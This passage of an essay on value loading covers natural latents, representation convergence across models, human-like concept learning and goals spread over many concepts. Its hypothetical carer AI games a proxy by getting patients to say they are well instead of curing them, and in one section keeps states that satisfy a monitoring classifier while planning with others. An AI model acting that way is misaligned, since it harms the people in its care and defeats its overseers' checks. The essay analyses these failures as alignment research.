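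The exact bias nearly satisfies a looser kind of redundancy, which requires only that the second batch add little to what the first already shows about the latent. Here the second batch adds about half a bit. In August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a latent of this looser kind exists, so does a strict one that is nearly as good. The proof had a fatal flaw, and in August 2026 Lorell replaced it with a computer-checked proof, produced with the help of language models, that the strict latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the loose one's. Others have since reduced the factor to 96. Trials suggest that the true figure is around 2, but with a factor of 96, a loose latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a strict one with an error below 0.96 bits, which is nearly as much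 information as a yes-or-no answer can carry.

### A rule for choosing what a goal may mention

The theorem suggests that a designer could tie the AI's goal only to concepts that meet the two conditions, and leave the AI free to form, encode and revise all its other concepts. She can write this constraint down before she knows what the AI will learn, because the conditions are stated only in terms of the observables and their probabilities.

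The conditions can also apply to different parties. The central theorem requires only that the person's concept be redundant and that the AI's latents mediate. So the designer has to check that each of several parts of the record is enough to show whether the woman is well. The AI's model has to explain why those parts go together, and any AI that predicts well should come close to that if we count all its latents at once.

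Diamond seems to qualify. Either the way a stone bends light or the way it scatters X-rays is nearly enough to identify it as diamond. Any new physics that explains why these two measurements go together must therefore contain the information that the stone is diamond, whether or not that physics includes atoms. This avoids the dilemma of the search program, whose description of diamond was either too loose or too closely tied to one theory of matter. The isotopes are still a problem, because neither measurement reliably shows how many neutrons an atom has, and the theorem gives no guarantee for distinctions that can't be read from at least two observables.

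The guarantee is only that a translation exists. A perfect translation existed after the carer AI's rotation, but the AI's goal still failed. Wentworth and Lorell similarly say that two people talking still have to work out which words go with which natural latents. Redundancy can help the designer find the translation. After each round of learning, she can refit the readout to the new representation, using cases in which either half of the record alone is enough to tell who is well.

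It also gives her a warning sign when the AI optimises hard. If the AI gets a sick woman to say she is well, her words will conflict with her uneaten breakfast, and the equation f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) that defined the concept will visibly fail. A more capable AI might make both halves of the record indicate that she is well. Redundancy can't help then, because it defines "well" by what the two halves agree on.

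### When the predictions differ, or the world is cut up differently

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not small disagreements between Alice's predictions and Bob's, as Wentworth and Lorell had shown the year before in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust to Tiny Mixtures*. In one counterexample of this kind, a communication line carries a million random bits, with input X₁ and output X₂. Alice is almost certain that the line copies its input perfectly, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, but each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because on his theory there is no correlation to explain. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which is tiny next to a million.

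The counterexample is less contrived than it may look. A single transmission would settle the argument, but the two agents have not yet seen that evidence, and an AI that plans something new is often in the same position. The disagreement is also likely to be largest where it matters, because people want an AI that predicts better than they do, and wherever it does, the assumption of shared predictions is false. One commenter on the paper hoped for a theorem under which an AI only slightly better than humanity at predicting some part of the world would have to share our concepts there. Wentworth agreed that this would follow if the theorems held for approximate agreement. He said they don't always, although a version built on shortest programs does better.

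Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same observables, and the division determines which concepts they find. Suppose we split the carer AI's records into mornings and evenings. Whatever lasts all day is then redundant, including the woman's health, her accent and the wallpaper. If we split the records by patient instead, her health is no longer redundant, but whatever the patients share is, such as the season and the menu. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski finds the same starting point in condensation, a related theory by Sam Eisenstat. Both theories assume that two agents agree on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and try to derive shared abstract concepts from them. Specifying these variables by hand is a much smaller task than defining "well", but the designer's choice of how to divide the data still determines some of the goal's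 meaning.

### Could "wellbeing" or "consent" qualify?

A natural latent does not always exist. An exact one exists only if the observables satisfy some strict constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are independent given that shared value. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the interesting cases are approximate.

Some parts of wellbeing do well on this test. A broken hip, for example, shows in both an X-ray and the way a person walks. Depression does worse. Demski notes that people talk about it as one hidden cause of the symptoms, while many psychologists think it is a cluster of phenomena that reinforce one another. If poor sleep lowers mood directly, the two stay connected even after we know whether the person is depressed, so "depression" doesn't mediate between them. It isn't redundant across them either, since poor sleep alone doesn't show that someone is depressed. Plenty of people sleep badly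 because they have a baby. Splitting by time looks more promising, with X₁ as a full record of the patient in one week and X₂ as a full record of the next. Either week might then be enough to show that she was depressed, provided she didn't recover in between.

Suppose half of all patients are well, and the AI's latents mediate perfectly. The total uncertainty about whether a patient is well is then 1 bit, and the theorem's bound depends on how often each half of the record gives the right answer.

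| Each half is right | Redundancy error | Uncertainty the theorem still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 99% of the time | 0.08 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 99.9% of the time | 0.01 bits | 0.02 bits |

Two independent signs that were each right nine times in ten would please a doctor, but they guarantee almost nothing here. The real translation may be much better than the bound. Still, much of what people mean by wellbeing is private, and Wentworth's essay stresses that we care whether a smile is happiness or a rictus grin. A commenter on the 2025 paper said more generally that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining, and Wentworth agreed.

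"Consent" raises a different worry. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that an advanced AI that has learned to pick out dogs and tables will probably keep using much the same features as we do, but will probably replace our physics concepts with better ones. The essay makes a weaker claim about concepts that people make up for a purpose, like a pawn in chess. Nothing about a piece of wood makes it a pawn, and nobody would think of the category without the game. Consent is partly like this, because it depends on rules about who can agree to what and how much they have to understand.

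In routine cases, a signed form and a recording of the conversation will agree, so an outside observer could recover "she consented" from either. People argue about the cases in which the patient signed but didn't understand, and there the form and the conversation disagree. Moreover, the observer recovers the rule that this society applies, which may be wrong. Pärnpuu's machine in the slave-owning society could have found a perfectly redundant but wrong concept of "person" in the laws, the sale records and everyday speech. Redundancy keeps a concept's referent stable when the AI's model changes, but it doesn't help if the designer picked a bad concept.

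### The natural abstraction hypothesis

So far the theorem concerns only what an AI's latents determine, so the AI might still never use our concepts. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the stronger claim that some summaries of the world are so good that a wide variety of minds will come to use them. Natural latents give it some support. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables, so a system that has to predict one from the other with limited bandwidth will tend to pass that variable along. It is also the largest variable that is redundant across the observables, so it suits a system that must cope with losing any one input. Wentworth and Lorell offer these as reasons to expect convergence, not as proofs.

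*Abstractions are not Natural*, a sceptical essay, argues that minds share concepts because the minds are alike. An AI with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", and someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one. The essay's main example is a game on a grid of 36 pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and flips pixels between black and white. If the score rewards black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, a player with little memory will find the concept "top half" useful. A player with unlimited memory could instead list what to do at each pixel. A player rewarded for a white rim and a black centre would have no use for "top half", even with the same senses and memory as the first player.

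Replying in the comments, Wentworth concedes only part of this. He agrees that minds need to live in mostly the same environment, but argues that different senses matter less as capability grows, since people can't see infrared or radio waves but came to find both concepts useful. He does not concede that different goals or constraints would prevent convergence. If highly capable systems failed to converge because their goals differed, he would count that as one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis. But the systems must be general. He thinks each environment has a definite, discrete set of natural abstractions, and that a capable agent needs nearly all of them, while a narrow one needs only a few.

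That makes the hypothesis testable, though not with the pixel game. It also makes it least informative about weak or specialised systems. Their designers would have to create the similarity themselves, for instance by giving the AI human-like ways of learning.

### What separately trained networks have in common

Wentworth and Lorell cite neural networks as evidence that convergence already happens. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) summarises it, models learn surprisingly similar representations even when they differ in architecture, data and training objective, and these representations become more similar as the models get better at their tasks. The hypothesis is that all of them are approaching one true representation of the world. The 2026 paper adds that researchers still don't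 agree on what that representation would be.

Later measurements have narrowed the claim. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed what they called an Aristotelian alternative. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, the usual similarity scores rise with model size and the number of layers compared, even when the representations are no more alike. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the scores expected by chance. After the correction, similarity in the overall shape of two representations mostly stopped increasing with scale, while agreement about which items lie near each other kept increasing. So larger models increasingly agree that, say, a spaniel's nearest neighbours are other dogs, but they don't agree on the distances.

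However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the global trend when researchers apply it to the best score over many pairs of layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Some of the similarity does not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On one standard measure of similarity between models, those with random, untrained weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. This suggests that a shared architecture makes the models alike before training, and that training makes them less so. The paper proposes that language models come to share a way of perceiving their inputs but differ in how they reason about them.

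For value loading, it also matters in what way two models are alike. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) looked at four models. Concepts on related topics clustered together reliably in three of them, but true synonyms in different wording did so in only one. This suggests that the models share statistics about which words appear together more than they share meanings. For the carer AI, "well" and "says she is well" appear together constantly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that two models can have similar internal structures without anyone having shown what those structures represent. Two carer AIs that had both learned to track what patients say, rather than whether they are well, would agree perfectly.

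A goal depends on particular concepts, and an overall similarity score doesn't show whether any one of them carries over. Sadeghi and Becker tested this directly in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026), using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In each model they looked for concept directions, the directions in the space of internal states along which a concept varies. The main concepts were truthfulness, taken from true and false answers to questions, and sentiment, taken from good and bad reviews. Researchers can use a direction as a probe, to read off whether the concept is present, or for steering, by adding it to the internal state to push the model towards the concept.

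To carry directions from one model to another, they fitted a linear map on 12,800 neutral texts unrelated to either concept. Steering directions and probes need different rules. A steering direction is a shift in the internal state, so it goes through the map from the old model to the new one, whereas a probe is a function of the state, so it goes through the transpose of the map from the new model to the old one. The two rules give the same answer for a pure rotation, which is why rotating the carer AI's readout along with its encoding was enough. Real models have different numbers of dimensions and different scales, so the steering rule would be the wrong one for moving a goal's readout.

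Three models form six ordered pairs, and testing two concepts on each pair gave 12 tests. The transferred probes kept between 81 and 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the new model's own probes. The transferred steering directions kept between 44 and 93 per cent of their effect, and in 11 of the 12 tests they kept a smaller share than the probe did. But nine of the tests were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand. They warn that the maps fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral texts, which may explain part of the loss in steering.

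This is fairly good evidence that separately trained models encode truthfulness and sentiment in ways that a simple map can connect, as we'd expect from the natural abstraction hypothesis. It is less reassuring if we want to transfer a goal. The models' own probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one about 97 per cent of the time. A transferred probe that keeps 81 to 91 per cent of that advantage over chance ranks about 88 to 93 per cent of pairs correctly, so it makes two to four times as many mistakes. An AI that optimised for the transferred score would have that many more errors to exploit.

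A probe can also detect a concept very well without being the best tool for changing it. Within a single model, the best probe for recognising true answers had only 21 to 64 per cent of the standard steering direction's effect on whether the model gave them, at the same level of side effects.

Neither this experiment nor the similarity studies measured mediation or redundancy, so they don't test the theorem. Wentworth himself wrote, in the discussion of the 2025 paper, that anyone who tries to apply the results directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and agency. He plans to finish the theory first. The experiments do bear on how to find the map once we know that one exists, a practical question the theorem leaves open. Sadeghi and Becker's maps came from neutral text, with no labels for the concept, and still transferred most of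 the probe.

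## Giving an AI the human way of forming concepts

If minds share concepts partly because they are built alike, a designer could make an AI learn as people do and let that process produce its concepts. Kaj Sotala, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this in a 2015 workshop paper. As MIRI's *New paper* summarises it, the human brain seems to generate its concepts with a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. An AI that used similar ones might therefore form similar concepts, including fuzzy ones such as well-being or rights.

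A reader of *My new paper*, the discussion thread where Sotala announced the work, compared the idea to teaching someone about the moon by pointing at it instead of describing it. Pointing works only if the learner generalises from it as we would. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that an AI will do so, in a passage Sotala quotes in *Concept Safety* (2015). Children learn what "sharing" means from praise and scolding partly because evolution disposed them to return favours, and an AI given the same feedback might form a different concept. Sotala hoped that the mechanisms behind human generalisation would be simple enough to copy.

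### Concepts as regions in a space of qualities

Sotala adopts the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's account of concepts as regions in a conceptual space. The axes of the space are quality dimensions, such as temperature, weight and pitch. Colours vary in hue, saturation and brightness, and "blue" is a region in the space formed by those three dimensions. The dimensions describe experience, which can differ from physics. Wavelengths of light lie along a line, but hues form a circle, with violet next to red. An AI that measured only wavelength would put violet and red at opposite ends.

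Gärdenfors suggests that acquiring a new dimension is the hard part of learning a concept, and that dividing the dimension up to fit examples is comparatively easy. Until about age five, children confuse the amount of liquid in a glass with the liquid's height. If all the glasses a child has seen are equally wide, more examples of "more juice" won't help the child tell the two apart. A designer who chose the AI's dimensions would therefore control much of how it generalises, without having to draw the boundary of any concept.

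In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Sotala argues that rewards shape these dimensions. Suppose an action in one situation gives an animal food, and four other situations are each one step away from it. The animal benefits from grouping those four together, because they call for similar plans. If each step of delay reduces the value of food by a tenth, the four are each worth 0.9 of a meal, while a situation ten steps away is worth 0.35. DeepMind's 2015 game-playing agent organised its representations in a similar way. In *Space Invaders*, it placed some screens that looked different but had similar expected scores close together, and separated similar-looking screens with different expected scores.

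Sotala defines human values as concepts that group situations in which we have been rewarded, and that we have come to value for their own sake. If he is right, an AI with a human learning rule but different rewards would form different concepts.

He later came to think that concepts also depend heavily on people's tasks and tools. Traditional navigators in the Pacific steer between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it sometimes doesn't exist. The navigators, in turn, had great trouble with charts drawn from above. Both groups had human brains and were thinking about the same sea, yet they understood navigation differently. This is a serious problem for the 2015 proposal, because the designer would have to reproduce the relevant human tasks too. Wentworth replies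 that tasks affect only which concepts a mind picks from a fixed set. Even then, an AI could pick concepts we don't use.

### Signals an animal is born with

The designer's problem has a parallel in evolution. Genes could produce a tongue that responds to sugar and salt, but they could not encode "ripe fruit" or "salt lick" as finished concepts. The animal learns which places, smells and shapes lead to those tastes. Its concepts change throughout its life, but its receptors keep responding to the same chemicals.

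The value of a signal can still vary. Rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste, but Sotala cites an experiment in which rats deprived of salt came to like it. They began to want it even before they had tasted it while deprived. The taste and its link to salt stayed the same, but the rats' response depended on their need for salt.

A similar signal could repair the carer AI. Suppose everyone it looks after wears a wristband that reports "well" for 80 per cent of healthy people and 20 per cent of ill ones, whatever they say about themselves. After the rotation, the AI fits a new readout that predicts the wristband's report from its two units. Given enough cases, including some people whose words are untrue, it arrives at

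0.2 + 0.52 × (first unit) − 0.30 × (second unit)

As in the earlier repair, the terms in s (what people say) cancel, which leaves 0.2 + 0.6w, where w is their health. The readout again depends only on health, even though the wristband is wrong one time in five, because its errors are unrelated to what people say.

If the wristband also responds to a cheerful voice, its average report might be 0.1 + 0.6w + 0.2s. A readout fitted to these reports gives words a third as much weight as health. But getting someone to say they are well takes only a fifth of the effort of curing them. With 100 units of effort, the AI again does better by getting all hundred people to say they are well, which gains 20, than by curing twenty, which gains 12, or 16 if those twenty also say so.

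Animals' signals have the same weakness. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy. A diamond maximizer could use a jeweller's thermal tester, which identifies diamond by how quickly it conducts heat, but moissanite, a form of silicon carbide, conducts heat well enough to pass. These signals are still harder to fake than a picture on a webcam. An animal can't eat the same fruit twice, but an AI rewarded for each positive test could test one diamond for ever, so the reward also needs a rule for counting diamonds.

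Sotala's theory of values offers a partial solution, because people go on valuing some things after the original reward has stopped. An AI that had come to value health itself would have no reason to tamper with the wristband. But the wristband would then no longer correct the AI's goal if its concept of health drifted. Designers who copy the human motivational system more fully face the same choice between a reward signal the AI can cheat and a value that no signal corrects.

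### States that a classifier trained on brains can read

Sotala also suggested a direct constraint on training, based on a method neuroscientists use to test whether two experiences have related neural representations. For example, they train a classifier to distinguish brain scans of people looking at apples from scans of people looking at bananas, then test it on scans of people touching the same fruit. If it does better than chance, the brain represents seeing and touching the fruit in related ways.

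In 2011, Shinkareva and colleagues scanned the brains of twelve people as they viewed tools and dwellings, shown as written words and as line drawings. For each person in turn, they trained a classifier on the other eleven people's word scans and used it to sort that person's picture scans into the two categories. It sorted them reliably for eight of the twelve. This is some evidence that people represent tools and dwellings similarly, though sorting scans into two broad categories is much simpler than identifying a concept such as "consent".

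Sotala proposed training the AI to predict the world while also requiring that a classifier trained on human neural data correctly sort the AI's internal states by concept. Someone would first have to map brain scans and AI states into a common space. He compares this to translation research that trained English and Chinese word vectors together and pulled known translations close to each other. Translations the researchers had not supplied also ended up close together.

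The constraint would penalize the encoding for moving away from a fixed readout, which training on prediction alone does not do. How much movement it allows depends on the classifier. Suppose the classifier counts a person as well whenever the carer AI's first unit is above 0.5. If the encoding rotates by 20 degrees, that unit holds 0.94w + 0.34s, where w is whether she is well and s is whether she says she is. An ill woman who says she is well scores 0.34, and a well woman who says she is ill scores 0.94, so the classifier still sorts both correctly. It makes no mistakes until the rotation reaches 30 degrees, but beyond 11.3 degrees the AI already gains more for its effort by getting people to say they are well than by making them well. A penalty on the exact score would be stricter. Even then, the AI could keep one set of states that satisfies the classifier and plan with another.

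In the comments, a user called jacob_cannell proposed a network that would translate the AI's thoughts into English. Sotala replied that the translator would need constant retraining because the AI's world model would keep changing, and that nobody would have fully reliable training data without already knowing what the new concepts meant. Cannell suggested training the translator and the world model together. That would help them stay consistent with each other, but both could still drift away from what people mean.

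### What else a human learner has

The 2015 abstract lists four main difficulties: human thought is embodied, it retains evolutionary leftovers, concepts are social, and someone has to compare the AI's concepts with ours.

A person's concept of a dog includes how its fur feels and how to throw it a ball, so an AI without a body may lack part of the concept. Human ratings can supply some of what is missing. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) trained language models to predict people's ratings of how strongly a word involves particular senses and actions. This reorganised the models' concepts, and the English-trained one gained human-like peaks for hearing and mouth movements. Training in a question-and-answer format changed little, so the designer has to know which kind of human data to collect.

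Emotions are an evolutionary leftover that groups events with no physical features in common. Losing a first love and losing a treasured possession both cause sadness, and an AI without sadness may have no reason to group them. Cannell argued that the cortex learns almost everything with one general algorithm, which would leave little else to copy. Sotala thought that evolution had probably tuned that algorithm to our ancestors' tasks. A simple copy of the learning rule would achieve less the more evolution had tuned it.

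Concepts also come from other people. Sotala describes how temples in Orissa, India, are divided into zones of increasing purity. Foreigners and dogs may stand near the entrance, bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. Children who grow up with such rules may later find ideas of sacredness obvious. An AI that learned concepts as children do would need a society to learn them in, which its designer would have to choose.

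### Training vision models on human similarity judgements

Researchers have made the most measurable progress on the fourth difficulty, comparing concepts. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. Many such choices reveal which things people consider alike, without anyone having to define a category. The study was later published in *Nature* (Google DeepMind, November 2025).

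The researchers started with a large vision model and existing human judgements about 1,854 objects. They fitted a linear transformation to the model's representations so that the similarities between them matched both people's choices and their uncertainty. The resulting "teacher" model matched people's choices 61.7 per cent of the time, close to the researchers' estimated ceiling of 66.7 per cent, given how much people disagree. They then used it to generate judgements for a very large number of new triplets and trained other vision models to reproduce the similarities.

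To test the results, they collected new judgements from 473 people at three levels of abstraction. Guessing would score 33 per cent. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Kind of triplet | Models before training | Models after training | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
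| Two pictures from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The trained models could score higher than an individual person because the researchers scored them against the majority's choice. The largest gains came at the broadest level, where one standard classifier had done little better than guessing. Before the training, that classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruit with similar colours or textures; afterwards, it placed them near other animals. The models' uncertainty about the broad triplets also became more closely correlated with how long people took to judge them, with the correlation rising from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

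This is good evidence that a designer can impose a human organisation on a model's concepts without listing them. The method also didn't make the models less useful, since they classified images better in 32 of 40 comparisons when given one labelled example of each class. However, it copies the results of human learning without changing how the model learns, so it supports Sotala's aim more than his proposed way of achieving it.

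It also leaves the carer AI's original problem untouched. The training compares representations by their inner products, and a rotation Q doesn't change those:

(Qx)ᵀ(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = xᵀy

Rotating a model's internal representations could break a goal attached to its first unit, even if the model still matched every human similarity judgement. Muttenthaler and colleagues penalised changes to the models' weights, which limits movement during that round of training but not in later ones. Keeping the similarities fixed does make the goal easier to repair, because two versions of a model that agree on all of them differ only by a rotation or reflection. The designer can work out which one from a modest number of situations that she can identify in both versions.

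### Context, language and morals

The researchers acknowledge that their models ignore context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When people see the three beside a picture of a deer, they pick the canoe, because the cart picture has an animal in it. Letting the context picture change the weight of each direction in the space improved accuracy by up to 15 per cent, and it helped even models that already had the human-similarity training. This fits Sotala's later view that concepts depend on the task. A designer who fixes one set of similarities therefore also fixes the context her raters had in mind.

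E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tried to teach models why people pick one of three items as the odd one out. They used 66 dimensions, such as "metallic" and "valuable", that earlier researchers had extracted from 4.7 million of these judgements. For each triplet, they removed one dimension at a time to find the one that mattered most to the choice. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension. They used the choices and explanations to train models that handle both images and text.

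The trained models agreed with people 56 to 57 per cent of the time, against a ceiling of 68.7 per cent. Compared with having the same models reason step by step without training, training raised agreement by 3.4 and 4.7 percentage points for the two smaller models. It added only 0.8 points for the largest, which already did better untrained. Simply telling a small model the relevant dimension lowered its score from 53.4 to 49.0. The dimensions mostly describe objects, so they help little with concepts such as "consent" or "rights".

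It is unclear whether larger language models are more human-like. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models' word ratings matched people's more closely, but unevenly. The models separated living from non-living things most sharply, while for people the clearest distinction concerned space. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026), larger models matched human similarity judgements slightly less well, though this may be because the researchers examined only the final layer.

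*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models encode moral concepts with the same structure as human judgement. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a more limited resemblance. Reblitz-Richardson looked for the directions of six concerns that a well-known psychological theory treats as basic: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for comparable non-moral concepts.

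The theory predicts that the first three concerns, which protect individuals, should form one cluster, and that the last three, which bind groups together, should form another. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this, and the most consistent pairing, care with sanctity, took one concern from each cluster. But six concerns can be split into two sets of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a one-in-ten chance of arising by luck. The models were also small, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. We can say that these models distinguish the concerns, but not that they arrange them as people do.

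There is some evidence that human-like representations help an AI learn values. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023) had agents choose among described actions and rewarded the agents according to people's judgements of ethics, honesty, fairness and seven other values. Agents explored more safely and generalised better when their similarity judgements were closer to people's.

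*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) shows that an AI can infer the wrong values from a person's behaviour when its concepts differ from theirs. Suppose a woman refuses a cheap version of her usual medicine because she doesn't know it is the same drug. An AI that assumes she shares its concept of "the same drug" will conclude that she doesn't want the treatment. The paper recommends inferring a person's concepts and values together. To do this, the AI must represent the person's concepts alongside its own, even after its own have changed.

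### Concepts that no human has

All these tests use cases that people can judge, and the similarity between models and people may weaken in less familiar cases. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found moderate to high agreement between models and people on sentences that made sense, but lower and more variable agreement on sentences that didn't. For one model, agreement on the nonsensical sentences was close to zero in places. Such sentences are an imperfect substitute for new science, but people could still rate them for comparison.

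A far more capable system might also abandon human concepts. Cannell argued that there is one best way to organise a given set of data for a particular task, so good learners should converge on it. Sotala pointed out that this makes AI and human concepts alike only if the same organisation suits both brain cells and computers, and if the brain is already close to the best one. The brain may be close in perception, since people combine sight and touch almost optimally. Sotala expected it to be much further off in abstract mathematics, which is too recent for evolution to have prepared us for.

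Sotala compares a new concept to a new dimension. Creatures in a flat world might mark a rectangle as forbidden and then discover height. Their rule wouldn't specify whether they may pass over the rectangle. Human similarity judgements have the same gap. If every case that people have judged has the same value on some dimension, we can't infer from those judgements how much a change along it matters.

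American law traditionally gave landowners everything above their land, without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. An AI that knew only the old rule, not the reasons behind it, couldn't have made that judgement.

Sotala's tentative solution is for the AI to redefine an old concept in whatever way brings the most reward, with reward still defined over the old model of the world. A physicist who learns that location is not a fundamental property still doesn't step out of a sixth-floor window, because the fall would hurt as much as before. Sotala had no rigorous version of this but hoped it would extend to concepts totally unlike ours.

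It should work when a change along the new dimension affects something the old model already measures. In the 1946 case, the landowner, a farmer, won compensation because military aircraft flew so low over his land that his chickens panicked and killed themselves against the walls. The court used these deaths to help decide how far up his property went. But if two of an AI's plans differ only in ways that no human concept captures, the old reward gives them the same score, and the AI will choose whichever is easier to carry out.

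## Spreading a goal over many concepts

An AI that formed concepts as people do would also revise them as people do. People change their minds about what counts as a person, a pet or a fair wage, and most of them stay about as kind as they were before. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore (2014) argues that this is because human motivation doesn't rest on any single concept. He wants AI built the same way, with a very large number of concepts that each influence behaviour a little. The designer would constrain how motivation is organised and leave the concepts to learning, accepting that any one of them may drift and relying on the large number of them to keep behaviour stable.

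### Many weak constraints

The paper's title refers to a scenario in which a computer told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore argues that such stories assume one kind of design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. An AI of this kind stores knowledge as symbols with definite meanings, states its goals in the same symbols and takes whichever action scores highest. If its symbol for pleasure comes to mean dopamine, no other part of its motivation counts against using the drip.

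He calls his alternative swarm relaxation. The system consists of many simple elements, most of which mean little alone. Weak constraints connect them, and each element keeps adjusting its state to fit its neighbours until the whole system settles. An early model of how people read words worked this way. If a smudge left the last letter of "WOR_" looking like either a K or an R, the model had a unit for "WORK" that supported K but no unit for "WORR", so the network settled on K without any rule about smudges.

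Motivation would settle in the same way. Suppose 100 concepts bear on whether a plan is good for someone. Each is connected equally to all the others, has a value of good or bad for the plan, and updates to match the majority. If one concept shifts and its value for the drip becomes good, the other 99 change it back to bad. This is an advantage over a goal with one readout. But if 51 concepts shift together, the same process changes the remaining 49 to the wrong value.

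In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala accepted part of the argument after long discussions with Loosemore. An AI that settled on dopamine drips would be ignoring a huge amount of context about what its programmers meant, so it should have failed much easier tests long before. For example, it might have written a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one. Sotala still thinks human values could be harder to learn than most concepts, and that an AI might pass every test and then extend those values in ways people would reject.

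As evidence that his design works, Loosemore cites about seven billion people as examples of it and says that no logical system has general intelligence. However, in the longer version he posted on LessWrong, he concedes that swarm relaxation systems with general intelligence "have not been built yet". Today's language models are closer to his design than to logical AI because they spread each concept over many units. But his argument needs their motivation to rest on many concepts that fail separately, and spreading each concept over many units doesn't show that it does.

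### Whether the errors are independent

In the LessWrong debate, he compared his system to a gas, in which a small group of molecules has almost no effect on the whole. A reader replied that this works only if the errors in the constraints are mostly unrelated, and doubted that they would be.

The same reader thought that someone would still have to translate between human and AI concepts. Suppose we want an AI to offer people choices rather than force them. Its world model may contain a distinction that matches ours in every example we try but counts some kinds of psychological manipulation as offering a choice. We would have to find the right distinction among the AI's concepts before we could use it, and those concepts may be very hard to understand.

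Loosemore's reply imagined a language with a verb that seems to mean "cook". It applies to rice, bread, meat and tea, but turns out also to apply to carving your initials on a tree and hitting someone on the head with a rock. He thinks a concept made of many weak constraints can't turn out to include such unrelated cases, and that different minds built from such concepts will tend to converge on the same meanings. He would also raise the AI from infancy and check its motivation at every stage, so that nobody would have to interpret an alien mind after it was finished. Regular checks would catch some deviations early, but only those that appear in the cases people check. His convergence claim is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it lacks the conditions under which Wentworth and Lorell proved a result. He accepted that his kind of system allows no mathematical guarantee of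 good behaviour.

How much safety the numbers buy depends on how far the errors move together. Suppose each of n concepts misjudges a plan by a typical amount σ, and the correlation between any two of the errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

This table takes σ as 1.

| Correlation between errors | Average of 100 concepts | Average of 10,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|
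| 0 (independent) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 (one shared cause) | 1 | 1 |

Spreading a goal over 100 concepts reduces the typical error tenfold if the concepts' errors are independent, but only threefold if the errors have a correlation of 0.1. In the correlated case, adding another 9,900 concepts barely reduces the error further.

The carer AI's rotation is a shared cause of error because it misaligns every fixed readout by the same angle. If the AI's score were the average of 100 fixed readouts from the same two units, that average would itself be one fixed readout, and a 30-degree rotation of the encoding would misalign it by 30 degrees. A system that kept adjusting its constraints might do better, but only if it had information from outside the rotated units about which way to adjust them.

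Optimisation can also be a shared cause of errors, as a commenter called Vadim argued under Sotala's essay. A program that recognises dogs in photographs and errs once in a thousand is good because future photographs will resemble past ones. An AI that steers the world towards whatever scores highest moves outside the range of cases it was trained or tested on. If it compares a million plans and misjudges one in a thousand, it misjudges a thousand plans, and the ones it overrates will rise to the top of its list.

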